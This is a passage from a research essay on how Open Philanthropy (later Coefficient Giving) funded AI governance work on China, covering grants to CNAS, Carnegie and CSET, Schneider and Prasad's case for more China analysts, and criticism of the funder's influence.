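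In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, gave a historical example of expert advice influencing policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to present their report on the Soviet arsenal to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a law to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered this only as an example of governance reducing a catastrophic risk from technology, but it is also an example of donors paying for expertise on a rival power.

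Muehlhauser admitted that he often couldn't tell which AI policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might favour less cooperative states with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, for an expected benefit of 40 units at $25,000 each. If there is also a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units at $50,000 each.

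Knowledge of China would help to determine whether American regulation does more good or harm, though Muehlhauser didn't say this. Whether regulation helps a less careful rival depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are and what rules Beijing already imposes on them. An analyst would struggle to answer both questions without technical training and the ability to read Chinese regulations.

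He said that Open Philanthropy funded advice and training on "great power technology competition", and he named CSET and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran AI seminars for congressional staff. He also wanted to find and support capable people through scholarships and career advice. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen later described a severe shortage of talent across AI safety and security, but they did not single out people who know China.

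### Schneider and Prasad's case for more China analysts

A much more explicit argument came from outside Open Philanthropy. In August 2022 Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, and Pradyumna Prasad, a blogger and podcaster, published the essay *War between the US and China* on the EA Forum. They entered it in Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for ideas about new causes to fund. The forum's page of submissions, *Cause Exploration Prizes*, gives its date as 12 August.

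According to Smith's *Cause Exploration Prizes* (2022), the essay won a $500 honourable mention, one of twenty awarded from more than 150 entries. Smith warned that a prize did not necessarily mean Open Philanthropy agreed with an entry's claims. The contest also had little to do with the AI programme. Open Philanthropy announced it as a prize for writing on global health and wellbeing and placed the four main awards under that heading.

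Schneider and Prasad argue that governments stumble into disasters when they misread each other. For example, they think that if Washington had understood the divisions between Japan's army and navy before Pearl Harbor, it might have designed sanctions that did not provoke an attack. They fear similar mistakes over China. They estimate that about 700 people outside the US government do China research that could inform policy in Washington, compared with nearly 6,000 economists who contribute to debate about the Federal Reserve. They warn that some of their counts could be wrong by a factor of two.

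The shortage starts with junior jobs. Schneider and Prasad estimate that think tanks and similar employers have only about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26. Many applicants need an expensive master's degree and then spend six months or more as interns before anyone hires them. Schneider and Prasad suggest that donors subsidise junior posts, combine language study in Taiwan with a job offer, and pay for courses on reading Chinese official documents. They think $10 million over two years could double the number of young analysts entering the field.

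They cite CSET as a model because its long-term funding gave researchers time to learn. In two years there, Saif Khan, a former lawyer, became a leading expert on semiconductor policy.

The hardest step in the argument is showing that better understanding would lower the risk of war. Schneider and Prasad estimate a 40–60% chance that a change in how the world deals with China could materially reduce catastrophic risk, though they call such figures hunches. A longtime CIA analyst of China who read the essay doubted that poor understanding contributes much to the risk of war, saying that interests and ideology drive policy more than analysis does. The analyst still thought the proposals were good and very cheap.

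OCPL's staff read the essay too. The lab's comment about its research agenda and BERI's support was a reply to it.

### Which grants concerned China

Before Open Philanthropy had its own website, Good Ventures gave the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, $100,000 over two years for its work on China and India. Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution* reproduces the funder's explanation that it had concentrated on US policy because it found it easier to understand and saw strong opportunities there. The funder hoped to support policy work in other countries eventually. The grant was partly a way to learn, since it came with private briefings from Brookings scholars.

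Most of the later grants for AI policy also went to American institutions, and few of their stated purposes mention China.

| Grant | Date | Amount | Did it concern China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for AI policy careers | By September 2020 | Not stated | Not specifically |
| Center for a New American Security, working group on military AI | September 2021 | $101,187 | Yes, it included Chinese experts |
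| Technology policy fellowship, 2022 cohort | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | Not specifically |
| Carnegie Endowment, international AI governance | March 2022 | $597,717 | Probably, since a China specialist led it |
| Center for a New American Security, AI policy and governance | July 2022 | $4,816,710 | Not in its stated purpose |

The smallest grant in the table has the clearest connection to China and AI. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Risks from Militarized AI* describes a group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts who would look for confidence-building measures, which are steps that help states avoid miscalculation and conflict. The grant's date comes from Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security*.

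The same think tank's much larger grant is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security Work on AI Governance* gives the original amount, and Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* shows that it had risen to $5,149,398 by April 2024. Good Ventures also lists a follow-up grant of $8,324,325 over three years. The think tank specialises in national security, so some of the money may well have paid for work on China, but Open Philanthropy described the purpose only as AI policy and governance.

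The Carnegie grant is the best example of funding for someone who knows both China and AI. Open Philanthropy recommended it for a project led by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy. He received another $443,732 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*.

The fellowship and the scholarships were for AI policy in general, though anyone in either programme could have chosen to work on China. Open Philanthropy lists fifteen fellows in the 2022 cohort, who received policy training and a full-time placement in AI or biosecurity. Five went to government offices, including a senator's office and the Pentagon's policy staff, and the rest went to think tanks and similar organisations. The scholarships, which appear in Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*, gave people flexible support to explore careers in AI policy.

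A few other grants addressed rivalry between states without naming a country. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation* records $67,000 for a Stanford centre to plan projects on AI accidents in the context of technology competition, which was the concern behind CSET. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy usually treated China as one topic within American AI policy and seldom as a field to build for its own sake.

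### Criticism of its influence

One objection is that a single donor has too much say over the advice governments get on AI. Open Philanthropy launched CSET, recommended more than $13 million for the Center for a New American Security, and paid for fellows in the Senate and the Pentagon. People also move between the funder and its grantees, as Toner did. A staff member who had overseen grantmaking announced a move to Carnegie in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, explaining that their job no longer involved much grantmaking. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, went on to run the RAND Corporation, and Open Philanthropy later gave RAND $6 million to spend at his discretion.

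Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy deliberately supports people who disagree with it and with each other. They cite two papers on AI and biological weapons, both by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. Their disagreement is good evidence that grantees reach their own conclusions, but weaker evidence that they choose their own questions, since both papers dealt with a risk that already worried the funder.

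Coefficient Giving has also been asking other donors to contribute. It says it can typically offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as those Good Ventures would fund with its next dollar. New donors would make grantees less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but the judgement of Coefficient Giving's staff would still shape the field if they recommended the grants.

Some effective altruists worry instead that grants to national security organisations intensify a race with China, and that outsiders can't easily tell what this money pays for. Open Philanthropy lists an AI grant of $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for an initiative on AI chip export controls. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Muehlhauser counts the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as arguably "concrete progress on worst-case AI risks". Berger and Oehlsen think it very important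 that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI.

That last view is in tension with the 2019 warning about superiority, though the two are compatible if a comfortable lead gives a country time to be careful. A developer two years ahead has time for a long safety test that it might feel unable to run if it were only a month ahead. But the country behind may respond to export controls by speeding up. Schneider and Prasad partly answer this by arguing that accurate research often calms people down. They write that senior US defence officials were using a figure for China's AI spending that was about 100 times too high until CSET helped correct it.

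People who distrust Beijing can make the opposite complaint, that the grantees are too ready to cooperate with China. Good Ventures lists two grants, totalling $1,167,513, for the Safe AI Forum's policy work. According to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, the forum also runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from around the world. The Venice statement that OCPL's researchers analysed came from one of these meetings. Critics could argue that China might agree to limits and then ignore them, or pick up useful techniques from the talks.

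How serious that is depends on what the two sides share. Advance notice of a military test, for instance, reveals little about how a system works and is most valuable between states that don't trust each other. Berger and Oehlsen seem comfortable with both approaches. Their examples of valuable policy work include research on international coordination and a bipartisan bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

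### The position by 2026, and how OCPL fitted

Open Philanthropy issued an open call for work on AI governance in July 2024 (*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*) and closed it on 25 January 2026, after renaming itself Coefficient Giving. One of the six subjects in its *Request for Proposals* was international governance, including cooperation between the most important states. Coefficient Giving expects to spend more on AI governance in 2026, but its staff will devote more time to finding gaps themselves and less to this call.

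OCPL suited these aims well. It studied the rivalry that Open Philanthropy had worried about since 2019, and its founders knew both Chinese and American policy. It also set up a fellowship to train others, and the 2024 call explicitly covered training programmes.

The lab was a poorer match in other ways. It gave evidence to the British Parliament, while Open Philanthropy had long found US policy easier to judge. Coefficient Giving typically starts new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year and prefers to leave smaller projects to other funders. OCPL's SFF money was far below that range in 2022 and only just within it in 2023 and 2024. The call also set a higher standard for general support, the kind SFF's donors gave the lab, and its criteria included a solid record of results. OCPL had few results by then, so a proposal for the fellowship alone might have done better.

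Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* in November 2024 that Open Philanthropy turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across. Even a strong application would therefore have been unlikely to succeed.
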